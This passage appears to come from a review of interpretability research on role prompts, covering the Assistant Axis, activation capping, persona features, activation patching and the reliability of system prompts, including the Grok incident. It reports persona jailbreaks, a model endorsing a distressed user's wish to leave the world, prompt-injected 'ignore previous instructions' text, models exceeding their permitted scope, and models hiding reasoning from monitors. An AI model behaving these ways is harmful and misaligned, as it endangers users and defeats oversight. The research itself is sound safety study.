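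The "drift" was mostly a response to the user's latest message, not a gradual slide. The content of that message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved from the previous answer. The drift was also reversible. When a jailbreak cast Qwen as a broker of insider information, its activations started far from the assistant, but they returned to the normal range after several requests for ordinary explanations. When then asked for help obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of its attempts, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

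A model is more likely to give harmful answers when its activations are farther from those of its usual assistant role. Lu and colleagues gave the model one of the 275 roles with an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The distance measured during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the character. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model complied more often as the demon.

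In one conversation, a simulated user in distress told Llama 3.3 70B that they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and later that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama was cautious at first, but by then its activations were far from the assistant end of the axis, and it endorsed the idea.

### Capping activations and its costs

To limit this movement, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes the residual stream only when its component along the axis falls below a chosen value. With h for the activation at one token, v for the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ for the limit:

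h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on an activation's component along the axis. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 3. An activation of (3, 4) has a component of 5, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and the activation doesn't change. An activation of (1, 2) has a component of 2.2, which is 0.8 too low. The formula adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.48, 2.64), whose component is exactly 3. The part of the activation perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

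Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of each network. They set the cap at the 25th percentile of the values recorded across default and role-play answers, which they describe as roughly the assistant's average. If so, the cap also slightly adjusts many ordinary answers, although Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, describes it as intervening only when activations leave their normal range.

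With the best settings, the jailbreaks produced nearly 60% fewer harmful answers (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary). Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and some settings raised them slightly. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama identified the signs of distress and encouraged the user to contact other people.

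These results probably overstate the method's benefit a little. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and limits and chose the best one on the same tests they reported, so its scores may partly reflect luck. Even after a 60% reduction from the rates above, more than a quarter of the jailbreaks still work. The four tests also can't show whether capping harms fiction or other work that needs a strong character. Capped Qwen would still take on the role of the insider-information broker, but it redirected the requests to legal alternatives or refused them.

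Small drops in score are hard to measure. In a further test that capped activations along the first principal component instead of the axis, Lu and colleagues switched to vLLM for speed and found that the switch alone lowered scores by 2 to 3%. They reported capping results only for Qwen and Llama, and none of the three models they studied was a reasoning model or among the most capable of its time.

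### Splitting activations into features

A single axis compresses everything that separates the assistant from other characters into one number. A sparse autoencoder does the opposite. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Training favors using the third alone, since that leaves the other two strengths at zero. Because few features are active at once, researchers can often tell what each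 one stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare three kinds of speaker in the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B. The model answered as its default self, played one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) or wrote a story about a character. Most of the messages expressed one of 25 emotions. The 42,500 samples activated tens of thousands of features, but most of these features were too rare or too general to distinguish the speakers.

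To check for sensitivity to wording, the researchers also replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as" and dropped features at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's that didn't persist after the change. After this and the other filters, 108 features remained at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. To find out what these features do, the researchers steered the model with each one in both directions and had another model describe the effects.

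Two features at layer 9 separated the detached assistant from a speaker immersed in a role or story, a state Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. They later found a similar feature at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of samples in which each feature was active. The last column covers samples in which the model continued a story without an explicit request to write one.

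| Feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Requested story | Continued story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4360 | 7.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 90.8% | 96.7% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 133 | 4.3% | 100% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 101460 | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.8% |

Feature 4360 seems to mark the start of a performance at the user's request, while feature 133 stays active during the character's speech. Suppressing these features made Gemma sound like an assistant trying to play a character, and it often began with an introduction. Strengthening them added literary language and mannerisms.

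The English teacher role activated feature 133 in fewer than half of the samples and was, by several measures, the role most similar to the assistant. The experiment didn't include an expert role, but one like "You are a physics expert" is closer to the teacher than to the talking dog, so it may cause little immersion. That would agree with Lu and colleagues' observation that models usually still identify as an AI when playing lawyers and debuggers.

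Gemma kept many of the assistant's features even when immersed in a role. A feature linked to validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and all four roles. At layer 9, the assistant had 30 features in common with the roles but only one with the characters in Gemma's stories. Gemma is therefore still partly running as an assistant when it speaks as a dog.

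The features also changed with depth. Layer 9 mainly had features for the kind of text to produce, including four that could interrupt a role and bring the assistant back as a commentator. The two later layers had no such interrupting features. Features for tone rose from 5 at layer 9 to 48 at layer 17, where the janitor's tone was "gritty" and the dog's "childlike". Features for particular subjects, such as teaching or machinery, rose from 2 to 24 and then to 42 at layer 22. The number of features that the assistant and all four roles shared fell from 24 to 20 to 9. The model therefore seems to first determine who is speaking and then add the role's style and subject matter in later layers.

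Strong emotions could trigger immersion without a role prompt, which links these features to the drift that Lu and colleagues observed. Feature 133 was active in 23% of the assistant samples where users expressed stress and 16% of those where they expressed anger, and some of the answers included stage directions. In a small test with 12 emotional conversations, Gemma became immersed at once, while Llama reached the level typical of role play by the fourth turn. But Llama kept repeating safety refusals in three of its conversations, so an active feature doesn't guarantee theatrical behaviour.

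Some of the labels depend on another model's judgement, although it agreed with a human annotator on about 92% of the answers. The researchers also tested steering with random directions as a control. Between 40 and 72% of these directions, depending on the layer, changed the text consistently enough to pass the researchers' test, so a visible change is weak evidence that a feature has a particular function. However, no random direction brought back the assistant or reproduced the contrast between detachment and immersion.

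### Where in the network roles diverge

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, place the separation between personas later in the network. They studied three models with 32 layers each and 14 personas defined by personality, ethics or politics. They gave the models short statements that a person of each kind would or wouldn't agree with, rather than role prompts, and compared the activations at the last token. The activations for the two groups of statements differed most in the final third of the layers.

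The size of the difference depends on the measure. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the distance between the groups grew nearly 70-fold, from 0.4 in layer 1 to 27.6 in layer 31. But activation vectors generally get longer from layer to layer, which increases every distance. The silhouette score avoids this problem by comparing distances within each group with distances between groups. It rose only from 0.50 to 0.79, where 1 would mean perfect separation. The statements were already fairly distinct near the start, presumably because they used different words.

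Cintas and colleagues also looked for the individual numbers in the last layer's activation that best identified each persona. The five ethical views shared 17.6% of all the numbers, while the four political views shared 9.4% and each had more numbers of its own. Moral nihilism and utilitarianism may therefore be harder to steer separately than conservatism and liberalism. The researchers point out that these are correlations, which they didn't test by changing the activations.

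Studies of personality traits find that traits begin to appear in earlier layers. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that information about a trait rises quickly between about layers 5 and 12 in most of the models it tested, then levels off. In *DPN-LE* (2026), opposite traits formed separate clusters from layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that the direction for a persona changes sharply at one attention layer (14 in Llama-3.1-8B and 20 in Qwen2.5-7B), then stays stable.

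These results are compatible, because the layer where a persona first becomes detectable may differ from the layer where its direction settles or where it stands out most. But they make it misleading to speak of a single layer where a model stores its role.

### What kind of explanation this is

This research does best on the first of the four grades of explanation. Researchers can predict that steering a model's activations away from the assistant persona will make it claim other identities more often, and that steering them back will reduce harmful answers to jailbreaks. Their predictions of how large these effects will be are much rougher, as the correlation between position and harm shows.

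Evidence of transfer across models and personas is mixed. The first component was much the same in three models, and immersion features appeared in two. But *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model has adopted. A vector taken from the default assistant may therefore work less well when the model is playing a role.

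The research hasn't yet established a full mechanism, because steering a model along a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Danilov and colleagues found that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour linked to it, probably because other features carry the same information. Different vectors can also produce the same effect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, and *Playing Devil’s Advocate* describes role vectors for doubt and scrutiny that reduced flattery even though they were largely independent of the flattery direction. Some vectors hardly steer the model at all, like the occupational ones that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted from Llama.

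A role vector is also little help in explaining why a role helps with one question but not another, because averaging removes the differences between questions. In the example at the start, the physicist role shifted the activations by (3, 5) on the first question and (3, 3) on the second. The role vector is their average, (3, 4). If the model got only the first question right, the reason might be the (0, 1) difference between that question's shift and the average, which the role vector leaves out.

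Benchmark tests measure accuracy more directly. Potertì and colleagues (2025) tested 29 role vectors on benchmarks, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites their work as evidence that models have directions for roles. But a benchmark score is also an average, so it wouldn't show which answers a physicist vector corrected, which it made wrong, or why.

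## Where causal accounts of role prompts succeed and fail

A model's activations can contain clear information about its role without that information affecting the answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes. In small models, these experiments explain fairly well how a role affects the first words of an answer. They haven't yet explained how a role affects a whole answer, or why it makes a particular answer right or wrong.

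### Adding a role to a task

Many requests have the form "As X, do Y", where X is a role and Y is a task. Xu asked whether a model handles such a request by adding the effect of the role to the effect of the task. For each combination, Xu ran four prompts and recorded the residual stream at the same layer and position:

| | Neutral task | Chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral role | h₀ | h(task) |
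| Chosen role | h(role) | h(both) |

The neutral role was "a thoughtful person", and the neutral task was to advise someone facing a difficult decision. Three subtractions then give the quantities of interest:

role effect = h(role) − h₀

task effect = h(task) − h₀

interaction = h(both) − h₀ − role effect − task effect

Suppose h₀ is (1, 1), h(role) is (3, 2) and h(task) is (2, 5). The role effect is then (2, 1) and the task effect is (1, 4). Adding both effects to h₀ gives a predicted state of (4, 6) for a prompt that contains both, without using any run that combines the chosen role and task. If the actual state is (4, 7), the interaction is (0, 1).

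Xu tested the prediction by activation patching. While the model processed the full prompt, Xu replaced the real state at one position with the predicted one, then compared the model's probabilities for the next ten tokens with those from a run without the replacement. Xu gave both runs the same ten tokens, so an early difference could not change the text on which later predictions were based.

The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With P for the untouched run and Q for the altered one:

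KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to the tokens that P favours. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in the untouched run and 0.6 and 0.4 in the altered one, the divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.4), or about 0.02.

Xu first combined four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks, such as writing a haiku about Monday mornings. The table gives the median divergence in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers.

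| Position of the replaced state | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First token of the answer | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second token of the answer | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

For two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.0004 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 51.4%, too small a change to notice. By layer 18, the divergence at the prompt's last token had risen to 1.371. Divergences were also low in the early and middle layers of two small Qwen models, and of Gemma when it was given eight longer roles, each a full sentence.

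The figure for layer 6 is limited evidence, because the altered position can attend to the role and the task again in the 20 remaining layers and correct any error. That would also explain why the divergence grows with depth, since a later replacement leaves fewer layers for correction. Measuring how much the sum itself contributes would require comparing it with a state that lacks the role.

Xu's vocabulary test comes close to making this comparison, and the sum showed no advantage. When the sum was substituted at layer 14, 58.3% of the answers contained words typical of the role, compared with 62.5% after subtracting the role effect and 66.7% with no change. Each condition had 24 answers, so these figures differ by only one or two answers. The test suggests that substituting the sum does little to disrupt the role's vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the sum supplies the role.

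The interaction is also larger than one would expect from the low divergences. At the first token of the answer in layer 14, the cosine similarity between the real combined effect and the sum was 0.935. The part of the combined effect at right angles to the sum is therefore √(1 − 0.935²), or 35%, as long as the combined effect itself, and the interaction must be at least that long. Yet replacing the real state with the sum gave a divergence of only 0.049. Xu suggests that the rescaling a model applies before each layer may absorb part of the interaction, but did not test this. A large difference between two activations can therefore have little effect on the next few tokens.

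### Why the sum cannot replace the role text

If the sum contained all the information about the role that the model needed, it could replace the role text. Xu tested this on the longer roles by replacing them with "a thoughtful person" and altering the state at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how much the model's predictions then differed from those with the full role text.

| Change to the prompt without the role text | Median divergence |
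|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| Sum inserted at layer 14 | 2.84 |
| Sum inserted at layers 10, 12 and 14 | 2.81 |
| Sum inserted at seven layers, from 10 to 22 | 3.04 |
| Real state from the full prompt inserted at layer 14 | 2.64 |

Inserting the sum closed about 7% of the gap. Even inserting the real state closed only 13% (last row), so errors in the addition aren't the main problem. Using more layers didn't help either. According to Xu, this is because fixing the state at many layers stops the model from passing on its own updates between them.

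The inserted state failed because it changed only one position. The prompt contained "a thoughtful person" instead of the role description, so later tokens of the answer couldn't attend to that description. The subtraction failed to remove the role because the role text was still in the prompt, where later tokens could attend to it. Xu's method therefore explains a single step well, but not the whole answer.

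### Tracing a role from its own words

Two other experiments patched activations at the positions of the role words themselves. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions under 16 identities, such as "good student" and "Asian student". The prompts for any two identities differed by a single token, so neither length nor sentence structure could explain a difference between the answers.

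On average, the model gave the correct answer a probability only 0.27 percentage points lower under student identities with negative attributes than under those with positive ones, though the difference was statistically significant. To get effects large enough to trace, Poonia and Jain selected questions that the model got right under one identity and wrong under another. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how much the score of the correct letter rose compared with the average of all four letters.

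The feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 3 and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11 consistently had the largest effects. In the first layer, copying the feed-forward output at the identity token alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every position. Soon after that layer, changing the identity token had little effect. The early layers didn't influence the final scores directly, so they must have acted through later layers.

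Some attention heads in the middle layers attended strongly to words for race or colour. When Poonia and Jain replaced the early feed-forward output with one from a "good" or "bad" identity, those heads attended much less to the identity token. This suggests that the early layers turn the identity word into a richer representation, and that the middle layers then carry information from it to the positions where the model forms its answer.

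Part of this result was inevitable because the identity token is the only one that differs between prompts, so every effect has to begin at its position. The more informative finding is that the first layer's feed-forward output carries most of the effect, since later layers could have relied on the token's original vector instead. Similar results in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B make this finding more credible, although Poonia and Jain examined individual heads only in the smallest model.

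Their interpretation of one comparison goes too far. Copying activations from runs with a neutral identity into runs with an Asian or white student had an especially large positive effect. They take this as evidence that the student's identity introduces a bias that hampers reasoning. But they had picked questions that the model got right with the neutral identity and wrong with the student's, so a successful copy could only help. On questions with the opposite pattern, copying from the neutral run would presumably make the answers worse.

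The second experiment looked at language models that rank search results. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, told Llama-3.1-8B that it was a search assistant and varied three words in the description: an adjective such as "reliable" or "clumsy", an adverb such as "accurately" or "wrongly", and the verb "can", "will" or "shall". This gave 300 positive and 300 negative roles, all with the same number of tokens.

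The three words greatly affected the rankings. On one test set, ranking quality under negative roles ranged from 0.094 to 0.555, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant passages come first. It varied less under positive roles. When the model judged one passage at a time, positive roles did better than no role and negative ones did worse. But when it compared two passages, some positive roles did worse than no role, and some negative ones did better.

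Wang and colleagues then copied the residual stream from runs with a positive role into runs with a negative one. They measured the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" as the answer to whether a passage was relevant, and calculated how much of the change between the two roles the copy restored:

restored share = (gap after copying − gap with negative role) / (gap with positive role − gap with negative role)

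If the gap is 2 with the positive role, −1 with the negative role and 0.5 after copying, then copying restores 1.5 of the 3-point difference between the roles, so the restored share is 50%.

In the lower layers, copying worked best at the role words. In the middle layers, it also had a moderate effect at the task instruction at the end of the prompt, and in the upper layers it worked best at the last token. Copying at the query or the passage did almost nothing, although both came after the role and could attend to it. A role such as "clumsy" assistant apparently has its effect when the model turns what it has read into a verdict, not while it reads the passage.

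This agrees with Xu's evidence that later positions draw on the role text. The steps also occurred in a similar order in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but at different layers. In Qwen, the role's influence began to move to the last token only around layer 20.

The same path may not apply to "You are a physics expert". The adverb had the largest effect of the three words, and "wrongly" is close to an instruction to give bad answers. Wang and colleagues treated "No" as the expected answer for a relevant passage under a negative role. A role that names a profession might have to interact with the content of the question, because a physicist's knowledge is relevant to only some questions.

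No single attention head accounted for much of the effect. The most any head restored was about 12% at the last token and about 6% at the role words. Wang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads with their averages, expecting the model to become less confident in the correct answer under both positive and negative roles. This mostly happened with negative roles, but with positive roles its confidence sometimes rose slightly. The heads clearly affect the verdict, but these tests don't establish what information they carry.

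### What it takes to show what a component does

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much such experiments can prove about an attention head. Quirke uses "role" to mean a head's function in the model, and the experiments involve no personas. But they use the same tools as research on role prompts, on models of the same size, so their results apply to that research too.

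Researchers often claim to know what an attention head does when removing it damages a behaviour, a probe can read relevant information from its output, and restoring the output repairs the damage. Quirke added a harder test by copying the head's output into a different prompt to see whether this made the model perform the computation that the head supposedly carries.

Five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on these problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. The heads' outputs contained readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's output at the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the drop on clock problems. By the usual standards, this is enough evidence that the leading head helps the model decide which operation to perform.

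Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but the same measure rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The copied output carried something general about the first prompt, and there was no sign that it carried the instruction to add.

None of the heads Quirke tested this way passed all four tests. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task type. Even if a transfer fails, the head may still carry a reusable instruction that the method missed. In Qwen, a vector for a comparison task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt didn't say which comparison to make, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

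By this standard, Poonia and Jain and Wang and colleagues have not shown that a component carries a role. They copied activations between prompts that were identical except for the role words, which is closer to repairing a prompt than to transferring a role. To test whether a head carries the idea of an unreliable assistant, researchers could copy its output from a prompt with that role into an unrelated task, such as arithmetic. If it does, this should worsen the answers more than copying its output from a prompt with a positive role.

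The vector for comparisons also suggests testing role vectors both with no assigned role and with a different role in the prompt. A vector that makes a model act like a lawyer when it has no assigned role might fail when the prompt tells the model to be a chef.

### Representing a role and acting on it

Steering with a role vector tests transfer, because researchers calculate the vector from one set of answers and add it while the model writes others. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built vectors for six occupational roles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, including pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporate law. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of the others. This kept the vectors from merely representing the subject of the questions.

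They repeated the extraction 30 times for each role and at several temperatures. They then steered each model with the vectors and had another model judge whether the answers fully expressed the role and were coherent.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated extractions closest to the correct role | 100% | 100% |
| Angle between the lawyer and law professor vectors | 49–53° | 37° |
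| Largest gain in role expression from steering | 22.8 points | 7.0 points |
| Combinations of layer and strength that raised the average role score | 37 of 70 | 0 of 103 |

Both models represent the roles clearly, but only Qwen responds strongly to the steering vectors. At temperature 1, steering raised the share of Qwen's answers that expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%. Random vectors of the same size made no reliable difference, so the gain depended on the vectors' direction. In Llama, steering had a reliable effect only at temperature 0.

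A control experiment with a vector for answering in French, built in the same way, narrows down the reasons for Llama's weak response. The vector produced coherent French in 76.7% of Qwen's answers, but on Llama it changed the language and destroyed the coherence of the text at every strength. The problem is therefore not specific to roles and may come from the method, since Chen and colleagues (2025) have steered the same Llama model with vectors built from pairs of opposite prompts.

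Even on Qwen, the vector was no better than a role prompt. On questions outside the role's field, the two methods produced similar results at a temperature of 1, with the role expressed in 27.3% of answers under steering and 25.6% under prompting. On questions from that field, the prompt succeeded 80.0% of the time and the vector 55.6%. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest that the prompt did better because it describes how the role reasons about its subject, but they did not test this. Their explanation would fit the view that a model keeps using the details in the role text, which are lost in an average over many answers.

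Combining the prompt with the vector at low strength gave the best results. In the settings where the text stayed coherent enough, the combination led models to express the role 5.0 to 7.8 points more often than the prompt alone did. It made Qwen's answers somewhat less coherent.

Steering did not stop the role from fading during a conversation. The researchers ran 18 conversations of 30 turns in each condition and scored every answer from 0 to 3 for how well it expressed the role. The table shows Qwen's average scores.

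| How the model received the role | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Role vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Both | 2.62 | 2.21 |

The effect of the vector alone appears to fade more slowly than that of the prompt alone, but the difference in rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Using both gave the strongest effect at the start but ended at about the same level as the prompt alone. The vector's effect faded even though the researchers added it at the same strength throughout, so the growing distance from the prompt's text can't be the only reason the role fades. The conversation itself may gradually weaken the model's response to the role.

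The length of a vector is a poor guide to how strongly it steers a model. Between 36% and 76% of the squared length of Qwen's role vectors lay along a direction that all six roles shared, which may be related to the Assistant Axis. Adding only this shared part raised role expression by 4.4 points, while adding only the remainder, which differs between roles, raised it by 16.9.

A model can also represent a role in layers where the role changes little else, according to *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026). They compared activations with and without 20 system prompts in 17 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters. Four of the prompts were personas, such as a Shakespearean actor and a kindergarten teacher. At every layer of the 14 smaller models, a simple classifier could tell personas from other kinds of system prompt with high accuracy. But on average, personas substantially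 changed the pattern of similarities among token activations in only about half of the layers.

Personas substantially changed 81.5% of the layers in Llama-3.1-70B but only 33.0% in Qwen-2.5-72B, so model size alone doesn't determine how many layers a persona changes. The actor persona changed more layers than the kindergarten teacher persona, probably because the actor's style is further from the model's usual style.

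The classifier's accuracy probably overstates how well the models represent personas. Usama and Chang used only a few prompts of each kind, each with 100 questions, so the classifier may have learned to recognise particular sentences. Their causal evidence about personas is also thin. They replaced activations in the most and least affected layers and found that the most affected ones mattered more, but they tested this on only ten programming questions and measured how much of the output looked like code.

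A prompt and a vector can also produce similar behaviour through different activations. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) describes directions that make a model's replies more or less empathetic, and measures how far persona prompts move the activations along them. A cynical persona clearly made replies less empathetic, but on average only about 3% of the squared length of a persona's shift lay along the steering directions. A few random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would capture about 0.1%, so the overlap is small, but larger than chance. Knowing that these vectors control empathy therefore explains little about how a persona prompt changes it.

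### From average effects to single answers

Most of the detailed causal evidence comes from small open-weight models. Xu and Poonia and Jain's studies used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion. A mechanism that differs between Qwen and Llama at this size may well differ again in the leading models of late 2026.

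Most of these studies also examined short outputs. Xu measured divergence over ten tokens and checked vocabulary in 80-token answers, Poonia and Jain examined the choice of one letter, and Wang and colleagues examined a "Yes" or "No". But some of the largest effects of role prompts, such as greater expert depth and more frequent violations of formatting rules, develop over hundreds of tokens. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues studied full answers but measured how well they expressed the role, not whether they were correct.

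Averaging also limits these accounts. Wang and colleagues averaged their patching results over ten pairs of roles and 100 examples, which shows the usual path of the role's influence but can hide exceptions. Poonia and Jain started from individual questions whose answers changed with the identity, but they also reported averages. They left it to future research to explain why a model with a given persona gets one question right and another wrong.

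Explaining why "You are a physics expert" corrected a particular answer would require identifying what the role changed on that question and predicting which similar questions it would also correct. Tracing one answer in detail wouldn't be enough, since Venkatesh followed a counting error through the layers of a model and still couldn't say which rewordings would cause it. The model's visible reasoning can't settle the matter either, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps and can better control what their written reasoning shows when told to.

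## How far prompts can be relied on to control behaviour

Nobody can yet explain why a role prompt makes one answer right and another wrong, but people still build products on these prompts. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts from company documentation and popular GitHub repositories for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, and the great majority contain role instructions. The collection isn't a fair sample of commercial products, because 1,107 of the prompts come from single-purpose chatbots, such as a German teacher for beginners, and only 32 come from official channels. The "role" category is also broad, and includes instructions to be helpful or supportive as well as instructions to act as a writing tutor.

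Prompts that assign a role often also contain rules about harmful content, security, tone and the use of tools. Developers like to put these rules in a prompt because they can edit it in minutes without retraining the model. Neumann and colleagues observe that model developers rarely report systematic tests of what their system prompts do.

Developers also rely on the model to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, and the user's message over text from tools, such as a web page. But the model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and this order of priority is a trained tendency that no software enforces. The model may therefore sometimes follow an instruction on a web page to "ignore previous instructions".

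### Side effects of ordinary instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that the AI company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself MechaHitler. xAI said the cause was a code update that had added deprecated instructions to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company took the chatbot offline.

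xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, describes how the company looked for the cause. Its staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of a prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. They identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

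According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce any leanings the user had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the thread. None of the lines mentions Hitler or assigns an extremist identity. A company might reasonably want a social media bot to match the tone of a conversation, which would be harmless in most conversations, but in a hateful thread it means writing a hateful reply. A human employee would probably have understood that the instruction had unwritten limits.

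Ablation is good evidence that a line made a difference, but it can mislead when lines interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause a failure, removing one at a time changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Testing every combination of lines would reveal this, but the number of prompts needed grows quickly, from eight for three lines to more than a million for 20.

xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. According to PolitiFact, the company had told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That instruction isn't among the three lines in the statement, yet Neumann and colleagues show that xAI deleted it on 9 July and added a milder version on 12 July. xAI may have tested the instruction and found that it played no part, or may have deleted it as a precaution.

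xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. The two causes don't exclude each other. If removing a line stops the behaviour, the line was necessary on that model. Another model might have ignored the line or refused to imitate a hateful post.

xAI also had to revise its corrections to Grok's prompt. To stop Grok from adopting identities it found online, the company told it not to trust outside sources about itself and to avoid searching for them. Willison notes that xAI later added "even when asked" to that instruction.

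A much milder case shows how ordinary testing can miss a side effect. In April 2026, to make its coding agent, Claude Code, write less, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

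Chance may account for part of the drop, since this was one test among several, but that is less likely because the drop appeared in both models. The first round of testing could easily have missed it. If an instruction lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%, a tester needs about 2,900 independent runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Comparing the two prompts task by task would reduce that number, but a few hundred runs would probably still be too few.

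### Long conversations and changing models

An instruction that works in the first answer may have less effect later in the conversation. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Li and others that models can drift from system prompt instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In their own 30-turn test of Qwen, however, the average score for a prompted role fell by only 0.18 points out of 3.

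That decline is small, but its importance depends on how it is spread across the answers. A fall of 0.18 could mean that every answer became slightly less like the role, which would hardly matter to a company that wants a friendly tone. It could also mean that 6% of the answers went from fully in role to not in role at all, which could be serious if the role includes a rule about medical advice.

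The number of turns may matter less than what users say in them. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. A test of 30 bland turns could therefore miss a failure that a single distressed or hostile message would cause. Repeating the role text at every step to prevent such failures also needs testing, because in *FinPersona-Bench* the repetition pushed different personas in different directions.

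A prompt can also stay the same while the system around it changes. Besides adding the length limit, Anthropic made two changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026. It lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive in those sessions until the company fixed the bug on 10 April.

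Neither change altered the model's parameters or the user's prompt. A user who noticed worse answers in March might well have blamed their own wording. Anthropic itself found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and it did not initially reproduce the problems in its tests.

A new model can change behaviour much more. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond the target they have permission to work on when they face a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and its successor did so in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A developer who switched models and added a warning about staying in scope at the same time could easily have credited the warning with the improvement.

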